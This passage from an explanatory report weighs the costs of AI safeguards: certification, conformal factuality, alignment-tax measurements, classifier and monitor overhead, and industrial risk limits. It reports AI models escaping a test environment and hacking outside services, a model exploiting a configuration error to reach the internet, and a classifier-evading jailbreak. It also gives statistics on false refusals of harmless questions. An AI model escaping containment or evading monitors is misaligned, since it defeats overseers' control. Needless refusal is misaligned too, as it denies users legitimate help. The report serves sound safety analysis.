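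At a perturbation size of 8/255, making the network provable lowers its ordinary accuracy by nearly 20 points. Little of this loss comes from the proof software, since the certified network's accuracy under attack is within one point of its proven accuracy. Most of it comes from training the network into a form the software can handle. If better software could certify the uncertified network, some of the loss would be avoidable.

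Some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes data on which a classifier does very well by averaging many faint clues. An attacker who can shift every clue slightly can reverse them all, so any robust classifier has to ignore them and be less accurate. This probably doesn't explain most of the loss on photographs, because people recognise them accurately and don't notice changes this small. Larger networks help. On a 400-category version of ImageNet, Hu and colleagues made their network four times wider, which raised ordinary accuracy from 40.5 to 51.7 percent and certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 percent.

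A certificate proves that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can be wrong. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer at the time of use. The stated set of input changes also leaves out most of those that affect real photographs, such as a different camera angle or a sticker on a road sign.

The software that issues certificates can be faulty too. Brau and colleagues describe a project that formally verified one such program and found exploitable errors in the original. In one demonstration, the flawed program certified 98.42 percent of a set of handwritten digits, although attackers could change the answers for more than the remaining 1.58 percent. A common shortcut computes a lower bound on L, and if that bound is smaller than the true L, every certified distance is too large.

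Language models are harder to certify because most are transformers, which rely on attention. This step multiplies parts of the input by one another, so no finite L covers all inputs. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at distances comparable to those for other image networks. Researchers have certified some text classifiers against a limited number of edits, but deleting the word "not" is a single edit that often should change the answer.

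### Deleting claims until the answer is reliable

A language model's answer can also contain false statements even when nobody has tampered with the question. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, limit how often this happens by deleting the least certain claims. Their guarantee resembles a chance constraint, where α is the share of answers allowed to contain an error.

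1. Collect n questions, let the model answer them, split each answer into separate claims and mark each claim true or false.

2. Give every claim a confidence score.

3. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off above which every claim is true.

4. Sort the n cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

5. In every new answer, delete the claims that score at or below that cut-off.

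With 99 questions and α = 10 percent, the method uses the 90th-lowest cut-off. If the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, its own ideal cut-off is equally likely to land in any of 100 positions, so it lands above the 90th at most 10 percent of the time. This argument doesn't depend on how the language model works. With n checked answers, α can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a 99.9 percent guarantee requires at least 999 of them.

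Mohri and Hashimoto applied this method to GPT-4. The share of answers without an error rose from 30 to 80 percent on short biographies, from 78 to 93 percent on general questions, and from 75 to 95 percent on mathematics problems. The method deleted fewer than half of the claims.

That is a good trade, but the losses rise steeply with the target. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on models given a reference text. At high targets, it often deleted so much that little or nothing remained. An empty answer contains no errors, so it counts as a success under the guarantee. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how many answers kept at least one claim and how many still held enough to answer the question.

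They then broke the assumption that old and new questions come from the same source. When they set the cut-off using GPT-4's claims and applied it to another model's, accuracy could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. When they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, accuracy fell sharply. Including similar false claims in the calibration data could restore accuracy to the target, but it left many more answers empty. A larger margin usually has this effect, and setting one requires knowing in advance roughly how many false claims to expect.

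The scoring step can be cheap. Chen and colleagues found that a small model that checks whether the reference text supports a claim did as well as much larger language models. (They put the saving in computation at over 100 times, though their own estimates give about 30 times against the most efficient large model they used as a scorer.)

The guaranteed rate is an average over all questions. If 90 percent of questions are about history and 10 percent about medicine, a system that is right 95 percent of the time on history and 45 percent on medicine meets a 90 percent target. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension that gives guarantees for separate groups of questions, which helps if the designer has chosen the right groups.

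Deleting claims one at a time also fails for reasoning, because a later step can depend on a deleted one. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a remedy that maps which claims support which others and keeps the chain of reasoning intact. The remedy assumes that someone knows the true map, and often no one does.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a framework for extending such guarantees to an AI system's effects on the world. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including any uncertainty about those effects. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or proves a bound on the probability that it does, and others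 can check the proof.

For an electricity grid, for example, the world model would contain the equations for power flow, with ranges for demand, weather and equipment faults. The specification might require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. An AI system, however opaque, would propose a plan for running the grid, and the operators would use the plan only if the verifier could prove that the frequency stays in range. This is the structure of robust control on a larger scale, and the proof no longer has to cover how the AI found its plan.

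Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the idea with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led. The aim was to build a "gatekeeper" that checks what other AI systems propose to do. Since 2024 the programme has funded mathematicians and computer scientists to develop languages for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs, and teams to look for early uses. This work is groundwork, and it has not given any general-purpose language model a guarantee about its effects on the world.

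The most obvious objection is that the world model may be wrong, in which case the proof may not hold in the real world. Supporters can reply that the model only has to include the truth among the possibilities it allows, as the set W does, and that a monitor can hand control to a simple backup when measurements stop matching the model. Fisac and Akametalu's four-rotor aircraft did something similar in flight. This reply is convincing for a power grid, which has well-understood physics, fast sensors and established emergency procedures. It is much weaker for a system that talks to people, because nobody can put useful bounds on how they will react.

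The specification may also be incomplete. For example, a grid controller could hold the frequency steady by cutting power to a hospital. Engineers can add a rule about hospitals, restrict the system to a narrow task, or forbid every effect that isn't on an approved list. All three work better for narrower jobs, and the approved list reduces the system's usefulness the most. Omissions are more dangerous in a capable system because it searches more thoroughly for plans that satisfy the rules as written.

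Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware up to social institutions, and argues that a mistake in a lower layer can undermine a good control above it. Flawed training data, for instance, can defeat a sophisticated output filter. A proof about one layer therefore has to state what it assumes about the others, and someone has to check those assumptions.

### Whether AI makes proofs cheaper

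AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, including proofs of theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. A small trusted program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. This should greatly reduce the work of verifying ordinary software, such as the payment service, the robot's filter or the program that issues image certificates. Faults in those programs weaken today's guarantees.

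AI helps less with proofs about neural networks themselves. Proving that a classifier is stable around one image takes little ingenuity but requires an enormous search through the ways its parts can interact. That search can run out of time, as it did for Melis and colleagues. AI could still help by designing networks that are easier to prove things about.

AI can also draft specifications, but someone still has to decide whether a draft matches what people want. The checking program will accept a valid proof that the agent never spends more than £5,000, even if the person who requested the limit meant £500.

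## Measuring what current AI safeguards cost

Most safeguards on today's language models come without a proof, but they still have drawbacks. Researchers and labs have measured some of these, including lower test scores, extra computation, lost time and worse service to users.

### The score before minus the score after

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the benchmark measure of the alignment tax to reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The measure is a model's score before safety training minus its score after. The paper counts any negative result as zero, so a model whose score improves is recorded as having no alignment tax.

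The measured effect of safety training depends heavily on the tests. Sun and colleagues gave safety training to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, and its average on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. On harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, its refusal rate rose from 4.7 percent to 47.7 percent. A lab that ran only the five general tests would conclude that the training had little effect on the model's usefulness. The two results appear to describe the same trained version, since its safety scores match exactly.

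Averages also hide changes that cancel out. The same model lost 6 points on one coding test and gained 1.8 points on a broad knowledge test.

A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, raised its average score from 73.35 to 73.84 after training, which counts as no tax. But one of the five tests, the AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, and the trained model answered one more correctly than the original. That question added 0.67 points to the average, which would otherwise have fallen slightly.

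Few researchers report how much of a difference in benchmark scores could be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 highly saturated, meaning that the best models score too close together for the test to separate them well. Without error bars, a measured capability loss of zero, or of less than a point or two, is weak evidence about whether a safeguard reduces capability.

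### What safety training did to reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured much larger losses in *Safety Tax*. They started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that its developers made by training the general-purpose model Qwen-32B-instruct on worked solutions. This training raised the average score on three tests from 40.8 to 63.4, but it also raised the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully from 16.7 to 60.4 percent.

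Huang and colleagues then trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour from one of two datasets. Every example in DirectRefusal has the same short reasoning followed by a refusal. SafeChain's examples contain long reasoning before the response.

| Test | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 13.3 | 30.0 |
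| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 48.8 | 87.4 |
| Average | 63.4 | 32.5 | 56.3 |
| Harmful answers | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal lowered the model's average score by 30.9 points, while training with SafeChain lowered it by 7.1. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight GPUs and left the model 8 points below Qwen-32B-instruct, erasing all the gains from its reasoning training.

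The result depends as much on the baseline model as on the tests. The SafeChain model scores 7.1 points below s1.1-32B but 15.6 points above Qwen-32B-instruct. The 7.1-point loss is the tax, because the SafeChain model and s1.1-32B differ only in safety training. But a company deciding whether to replace its older Qwen model would reasonably care more about the 15.6-point gain.

Training on SafeChain reduced capability less than training on the other dataset, but it also improved safety less, and the model still gave harmful answers to 31 percent of the harmful questions. Comparing the two datasets on test scores alone ignores this difference in safety.

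Safety training sometimes reduced capability without reducing harmful answers. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with LIMO32B, another reasoning model built from Qwen. Training on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by 8.1 points, while its harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. A DeepSeek model of the same size lost 1.01 points, or two of the test's 198 questions, though its harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. Huang and colleagues suspected that it lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had generated SafeChain's examples, so the training text resembled what the model already produced.

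### Methods that shrink the loss

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had the model restate each safety example in its own words, then trained it on the restatements. If a restatement was too long or commented on the instructions, they used the original example instead.

They used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' model, which averaged 57.8 on four reasoning tests before safety training.

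| Dataset | Reasoning after ordinary training | Reasoning after training on restated examples | Safety score, ordinary | Safety score, restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Restating the DirectRefusal examples cut the tax from 39.3 points to 9.1, so more than three-quarters of it was avoidable, if one accepts a safety score 3 points lower. Most of that drop in safety came from a test of disguised attacks. With STAR-1, the method recovered only 3.4 points, so unfamiliar wording can't explain the whole loss. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which has the model write its own safety examples, also cautions that the examples' closeness to the model's usual output doesn't by itself determine how well the model will perform.

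The choice of tests affects the safety score too. The R1-ACT models averaged 98.4 on the three tests, but they gave harmful answers about 40 percent of the time on a separate set of 1,000 questions.

Xie and colleagues also found that ten safety examples were enough to produce effective refusals. They suggest that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. If so, much of the usual training may reduce capability without adding much safety.

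Another approach changes the training step and leaves the examples alone. Each step moves the model's parameters in some direction, and the direction that improves safety may partly undo what the model learned about reasoning. Sun and colleagues compute a safety direction g_s and a reasoning direction g_r. If the two conflict, meaning that g_s · g_r is negative, they replace g_s with

g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

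Suppose g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−0.6, 0.8). The formula removes the −0.6 component and leaves (0, 0.8), so the step keeps most of its effect on safety and, for small steps, doesn't harm reasoning. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses a stricter version, which removes the overlap with several general abilities whether that overlap would hurt or help them.

Both methods protect only the abilities included in the calculation. Sun and colleagues derived their reasoning direction from mathematics, coding and knowledge questions, which contain little that a model is likely to refuse. This may be why the 7-billion-parameter model kept its reasoning scores while refusing almost half of the harmless questions that looked suspicious. Adding harmless examples to the training cut that rate to 22.3 percent but also lowered the average safety score from 99.0 to 96.1.

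Developers can also train for safety during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text that included about 1 percent synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. In scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 percent. It fell from 40 to 6 percent in scenarios for which the researchers had generated no matching documents. The average score on seven capability benchmarks dropped by at most 4 percentage points.

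This experiment has an unusually clean baseline, a model trained on the same text without the added documents. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so such baselines are expensive. Most of the benefit remained when the documents appeared only in the last tenth of training, so a developer could try the method on an existing model without retraining it from scratch. The four-point loss is still noticeable, and it may differ for a model hundreds of times larger.

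### Young's geometric theory

Better methods may keep shrinking the tax. In *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) theorizes that whether it can reach zero depends on an angle.

At each layer, a language model turns its input into a list of d numbers, which can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that safety increases along one direction in this space, v, and a given capability along another, c. Both have length 1. If training shifts the point by δ, safety changes by v · δ and capability by c · δ. The shift can't be longer than some limit B, because developers usually penalise training that moves a model too far from its starting point.

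Let α be the angle between v and c. For a capability change of ΔC, the largest possible safety gain is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

| Angle between the directions | Capability change when training pursues only safety | Largest safety gain with no capability loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | B |
| 120° | −0.50B | 0.87B |
| 150° | −0.87B | 0.50B |
| 180° | −B | 0 |

When the directions that improve safety and capability are 90 degrees apart, training for safety doesn't reduce capability. At 120 degrees, training that ignores capability loses half a unit of it for every unit of safety gained. Projection methods aim to avoid that loss, and training that does so still achieves 87 percent of the safety gain. At 180 degrees, no method helps, because every gain in safety causes an equal loss of capability.

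When the angle α between the safety and capability directions is near zero, a shift that improves safety also improves capability, so Young's description of such angles as the hard case doesn't fit the equation. The confusion comes from Young's tax rate, cos²α, which is the same at 60 degrees as at 120. It measures how much safety training is restricted by the requirement to keep capability exactly fixed, and a lab would want that requirement only if capability were about to fall. Anyone who uses the theory should therefore keep the sign of cos α, which shows whether safety training will hurt the capability or help it.

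The theory also divides the tax rate into a part that shrinks as models grow and a part that doesn't. The first part, which in control terms is avoidable conservatism, arises because a model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated directions overlap slightly by chance. In d dimensions, the average squared overlap between two random directions is 1/d, so m unrelated capabilities add about m/d to the tax rate. With 100 such capabilities, this comes to 2.4 percent when d is 4,096 and 0.6 percent when d is 16,384. The second part, necessary conservatism, comes from capabilities that share something with the dangerous behaviour. Young expects the tax on arithmetic and translation to fade with size and the tax on persuasive writing and chemistry to level off, because persuading people takes much the same skills as manipulating them.

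Young reports no experiments but proposes a test. A lab could measure the directions before safety training, predict which abilities will decline most, then train the model and check the prediction.

The theory assumes that safety and capability are each linear, so that a fixed direction describes each of them. At best, this holds only near the starting point, and a model that loses 31 points has probably moved far from it. The analysis also describes average inputs, while safeguards have to deal with people who search for the worst ones. And it takes the safety direction as given, so if a lab measured the wrong direction, the low tax it calculated could be for something other than safety. Huang and colleagues' results suggest another limit, since the same model lost 31 points or 7 depending on the dataset. For now, how a lab trains for safety may therefore matter more than the angle between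 the two directions.

### Computation while the model is running

Many labs add separate safeguards that check a model's inputs and outputs. These don't change the model's abilities, but they use extra computation in every conversation.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models trained to block requests for dangerous information, particularly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In Anthropic's tests, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training) from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version also increased computation by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

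That version checked inputs and outputs separately. An attacker could get past it by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", because the output looked harmless without the input. Anthropic then built a classifier that checks both together. It more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks but needed 50 percent more computation.

The 2026 version gets most of that cost back by checking in two stages. A cheap detector screens every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost of such a system as

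total cost = c₁ + f × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless conversations that reach the second. The cheap stage can be a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model has already computed in producing its answer. Cunningham and colleagues put a probe at about 0.1 percent of the model's own computation, as an illustrative figure, and a separate classifier at about 25 percent. If 4 percent of harmless conversations reach the classifier, the total is 0.1 + 0.04 × 25, or 1.1 percent.

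Anthropic reports a similar figure for its finished system, roughly 1 percent on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries. That is 500 refusals per million, compared with the 3,800 the first version would have added. Refusals fell partly because a false alarm in the low-compute stage now triggers a closer check instead of blocking the user.

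As far as Anthropic's testing can show, the saving didn't reduce safety. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, but no jailbreak that worked across many different questions. This is good evidence that the system resists those testers, but it doesn't guarantee that it will resist other attackers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that in a two-stage system, a prompt that evades the weak first stage never reaches the strong second one. They didn't test direct attacks on the probes in their own experiments.

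OpenAI's monitoring has a much higher overhead. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) puts it at roughly 20 percent of the inference computation being monitored (the computation a model uses to produce output), with large differences between workloads. At that rate, if a lab monitored work that took up 30 percent of its computing, the overhead would be 6 percent of the total.

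This system also starts with detectors that use little computation and check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass possible problems to a series of larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. False alarms can therefore take up time as well as computation.

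The 1 and 20 percent figures come from systems that do different jobs, so the gap between them doesn't measure engineering skill. Anthropic's classifiers look mainly for dangerous information in conversations. OpenAI's monitors check models that use tools during training and testing, looking for break-ins, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Judging whether a long series of commands amounts to a break-in takes more computation than judging one answer. Both f and c₂ in the cost formula are probably higher for OpenAI's monitors.

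### Time lost to pauses

In its statement, OpenAI also described a delay in releasing a model, an effect of safety constraints that benchmarks don't measure. In July 2026, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported the delay on 7 August.

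Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. During the pause, it strengthened its research systems, tested them against attacks and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs. Many other jobs involving Astra were also waiting to move to more secure systems, with priority given to safety research.

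*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns for the first time. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the hack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the engineers' time and any revenue lost by delaying the models.

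The overhaul didn't prevent another incident. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that in September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), and OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the restart covers reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's most advanced systems, and that OpenAI now bars internet access during frontier training. It is unclear whether the restart included the large run that OpenAI held back in August.

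The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 7 percent of a year for any project that stopped both times. Not all of that time should count as an ongoing loss, because moving work to isolated systems is largely a one-time job and some of the delay came from doing it in a hurry after an incident. The 20 percent for monitoring continues for as long as the monitoring does, and could rise or fall as models become more capable. Other research and product work continued during the August pause, so the company as a whole lost less than two weeks.

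### Who loses service

A false refusal denies help to a user who did nothing wrong. To measure how often this happens, researchers write harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Sun and colleagues compared several ways of training DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, using three sets of such questions and two sets of harmful requests.

| Safety training | Harmless questions refused | Safety score |
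|---|---|---|
| None added | 4.7% | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1 |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.1 |

Safer models tend to refuse more harmless questions, but not in proportion to their safety. SAVeR² refuses about a third as many harmless questions as RealSafe-R1 and scores only 1 point lower on safety, so most of RealSafe-R1's false refusals were avoidable. The comparison may overstate SAVeR²'s advantage, because its harmless training examples came from the same source as one of the three tests. Even so, it refused 39 percent of the questions on that test.

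These rates are between 40 and about 1,300 times the 0.05 percent in Anthropic's traffic, largely because the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions. Most people never ask anything close to what the safeguards are meant to block, but a nurse, a locksmith or a security researcher may do so every day. For them, the rate on difficult questions is a better guide than the average.

People also disagree about which requests a model should refuse. Huang and colleagues use a question asking for the "f word" in Spanish as an example of a harmful request. They count refusing it as a success, though a translator would probably call it a false refusal.

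The losses also depend on language. *Who Pays More for Safety?* compared versions of four large open models with and without safety training, using 1,800 harmless but sensitive-looking questions in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. An AI judge chose the more helpful answer in each pair. The loss in each language is the share of comparisons that the version without safety training won.

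Two equally helpful versions would each win about half the time if the judge always had to choose, so the share alone is hard to interpret. The difference from English is more informative, and the loss of helpfulness was generally greater in the other five languages. In most cases, users of those languages also got less protection from harmful answers. Chinese speakers got almost the same protection as English speakers but still lost more helpfulness with most of the models.

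Qwen3-32B's safeguards appeared to reduce its capability only slightly in several languages, but this was because they often failed to engage, which left users more exposed to harmful output.

Refusals account for most of the difference on the hardest of the three sets of questions. On the other two, the versions with and without safety training refused about equally often, but the judge still tended to prefer answers from the version without it, which were mainly more practical and more complete. Counting refusals would not detect this loss, and someone who gets a less useful answer in Korean has no way of knowing that a better one was possible.

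The study relied on machine translation and an AI judge, either of which could work less well in some languages than in others. But it shows why an overall refusal rate can be misleading. If the rate across all traffic is 0.05 percent, the rate in a language that makes up 5 percent of traffic could still be 0.5 percent.

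## Deciding how much conservatism is acceptable

A lab that knows how much capability a safeguard sacrifices still has to decide whether the protection is worth it, and whether to add more. Control theory offers little help, because it leaves the choice of ε to the designer. Regulators of factories, aircraft and nuclear reactors have had to make similar decisions. Most use some mixture of a fixed limit on risk, a duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and a comparison of costs with benefits.

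### One safeguard under three rules

Suppose a safeguard costs an AI lab $200 million a year. It cuts the yearly chance of an accident that would do $50 billion of harm from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. On average, it prevents $250 million of harm a year (0.5 percent of $50 billion).

Under a cost-benefit comparison, a measure passes if it prevents more harm than it costs, so the safeguard passes by $50 million. The stricter British rule, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), requires the lab to adopt a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the lab would have to spend up to $750 million on this safeguard.

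A fixed risk limit doesn't account for the cost of the safeguard. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 a year, the lab can't operate even with the safeguard, because the remaining 0.5 percent risk is five times the limit. If the limit is 1 in 50, the lab already complies without the safeguard and has no reason to buy it.

Suppose a second safeguard costs another $200 million and lowers the chance from 0.5 to 0.4 percent, which prevents $50 million of harm a year. It costs four times its benefit, so the lab could reject it under the cost-benefit comparison or under ALARP with a factor of 3, but would have to buy it under ALARP with a factor of 10.

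The lab needs an estimate of its total risk to apply any of the three rules. A fixed limit applies to the total directly, while the other two rules depend on how much a safeguard lowers it. The first safeguard pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of harm by at least 0.4 percentage points, and a factor of 3 makes it compulsory at 0.13 points. Safety tests usually measure a ratio instead, so a test might show that a safeguard stops half of all attacks. The lab can't convert that ratio into percentage points without knowing the total risk. Halving a 1 percent risk is worth $250 million a year here, but halving a 0.01 percent risk is worth only $2.5 million. These two rules also require the lab to put a price on the harm.

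Cost-benefit comparison also treats a 0.5 percent chance of losing $50 billion as equal to a certain loss of $250 million. A lab might be able to pay $250 million every year but go bankrupt from a $50 billion loss, and most of the victims would be outsiders who never agreed to the risk. A disproportion factor above 1 corrects for this only roughly.

### How gross is gross disproportion?

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The court held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it required were grossly out of proportion to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, also quotes a judgment that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should get.

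HSE has no formula for "gross", so its inspectors judge each case. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures HSE gave the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in 1987. Costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high risks to the public.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is about 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At about £1.3 million per death, plus smaller sums for injuries, the explosion would do £37 million of harm. Multiplying that by the annual chance and the 25 years gives an expected harm of £9,283. With a factor of 10 applied to that figure, the company might have to spend about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

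That is a small sum for preventing 20 deaths, and it depends heavily on the estimated rate of explosions, the number engineers are least likely to know well. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 a year, the company should spend up to £930,000.

HSE notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more, and it expects companies to allow for this. If a measure's cost-to-benefit ratio exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that uncertainty, the measure is not clearly unreasonable. The lab's second safeguard costs four times its benefit. With a disproportion factor of 3 and inputs that could be wrong by another factor of 3, the lab could convincingly refuse the safeguard only if it cost more than nine times its benefit, or if the lab had already used the most cautious inputs.

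The rules for counting costs and benefits also favour safety. Companies must count benefits to everyone, including the public and the emergency services, but only the costs they bear themselves. Applied to AI, this would let a lab count the revenue it loses through false refusals, but not the trouble those refusals cause a nurse who can't get an answer. That seems wrong for a safeguard whose burden falls largely on users.

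When repairs stop a platform's output, HSE doesn't let the oil company count that output as lost, because the oil is still in the ground. The company can count interest and some extra running costs. An AI lab that pauses a release also keeps its model, but the model, unlike oil, goes out of date, so more of the lab's loss is permanent.

In Britain, a company can't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, or to depart from established good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective. The requirement to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) therefore allows companies to weigh costs against benefits only for risks below a fixed limit.

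### What the fixed limits say

The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets an upper limit, above which a risk is normally unacceptable, and a much lower level at which it is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, risks must be made as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a guidance circular for manufacturers, gives probabilities for failures in large airliners. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed its safety goals for reactors between 1982 and 1986 and has published a history of them.

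| Regulator | Harm | Limit or goal | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Failure that would kill several people, usually destroying the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion | flight hour, for each type of failure |
| HSE | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | person per year |
| HSE | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | person per year |
| HSE | Any death, "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1 million | person per year |
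| HSE | Industrial accident killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | site per year |
| NRC | Large-scale core melt | 1 in 10,000 | reactor per year |
| NRC | Large release of radioactive material | 1 in 1 million | reactor per year |

The aviation figure is a risk per flight hour and HSE's are risks per year, which makes them hard to compare. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the aviation figure starts from a target of one fatal accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 types of failure that could cause such an accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion flight hours. If every such accident killed everyone on board, someone who flies 50 hours a year would have a yearly risk of about 1 in 200,000 from all these types of failure together. That is a twentieth of HSE's limit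 for the public and five times its "broadly acceptable" level.

A risk limit for each machine also doesn't cap the total risk. If a country had 100 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a core melt every year, it would average one melt a century. A risk limit for each AI model would likewise permit more total risk as labs release more models.

#### Where the numbers came from

Regulators mostly took these limits from risks that people already lived with. HSE compares one in a million with the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. To set the limit for accidents that kill 50 people, it used the risk that remained after improvements at Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial sites on the Thames. Ministers had judged that risk just tolerable. HSE warns that the figure may not suit other kinds of disaster, such as a burst dam.

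The NRC's final safety goals of 1986 limit the risk from a nuclear plant relative to other risks. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 5 people in 10,000 each year, the reactor should add no more than 5 deaths per 10 million people. A similar limit applies to cancer deaths within 10 miles.

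The core-melt figure had a weaker status. The NRC adopted it for a trial period in 1983 but left it out of the 1986 statement. In that statement, the NRC offered the figure for large releases as a guideline for staff to examine. The NRC describes the statement as a policy that influenced its decisions but was not a regulation.

HSE says its limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work and 1 in 21,438 in construction, both less than a tenth of the limit for workers. HSE set that limit for the activities that are hardest to control, and public concern often forces action well before a risk reaches it. Most of the pressure to reduce risk therefore comes from good practice and ALARP.

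The cost of avoiding a risk affects the limit too. HSE generally advises against new housing near a chemical plant if residents would face a risk of death above 10 in a million a year. This threshold is ten times stricter than its limit for the public, because refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with altering existing ones. The same reasoning would support a stricter limit for an AI model before release than for one that hospitals already depend on.

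#### Numbers nobody can test

Engineers cannot verify a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour through test flights. Under the sampling rule for chance constraints, 99.9 percent confidence would require 6.9 billion flight hours without a failure, which would take a single aircraft nearly 800,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, which they can measure. For example, if an aircraft crashes only when two independent parts both fail, and their failure probabilities are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, the probability of a crash is one in a billion.

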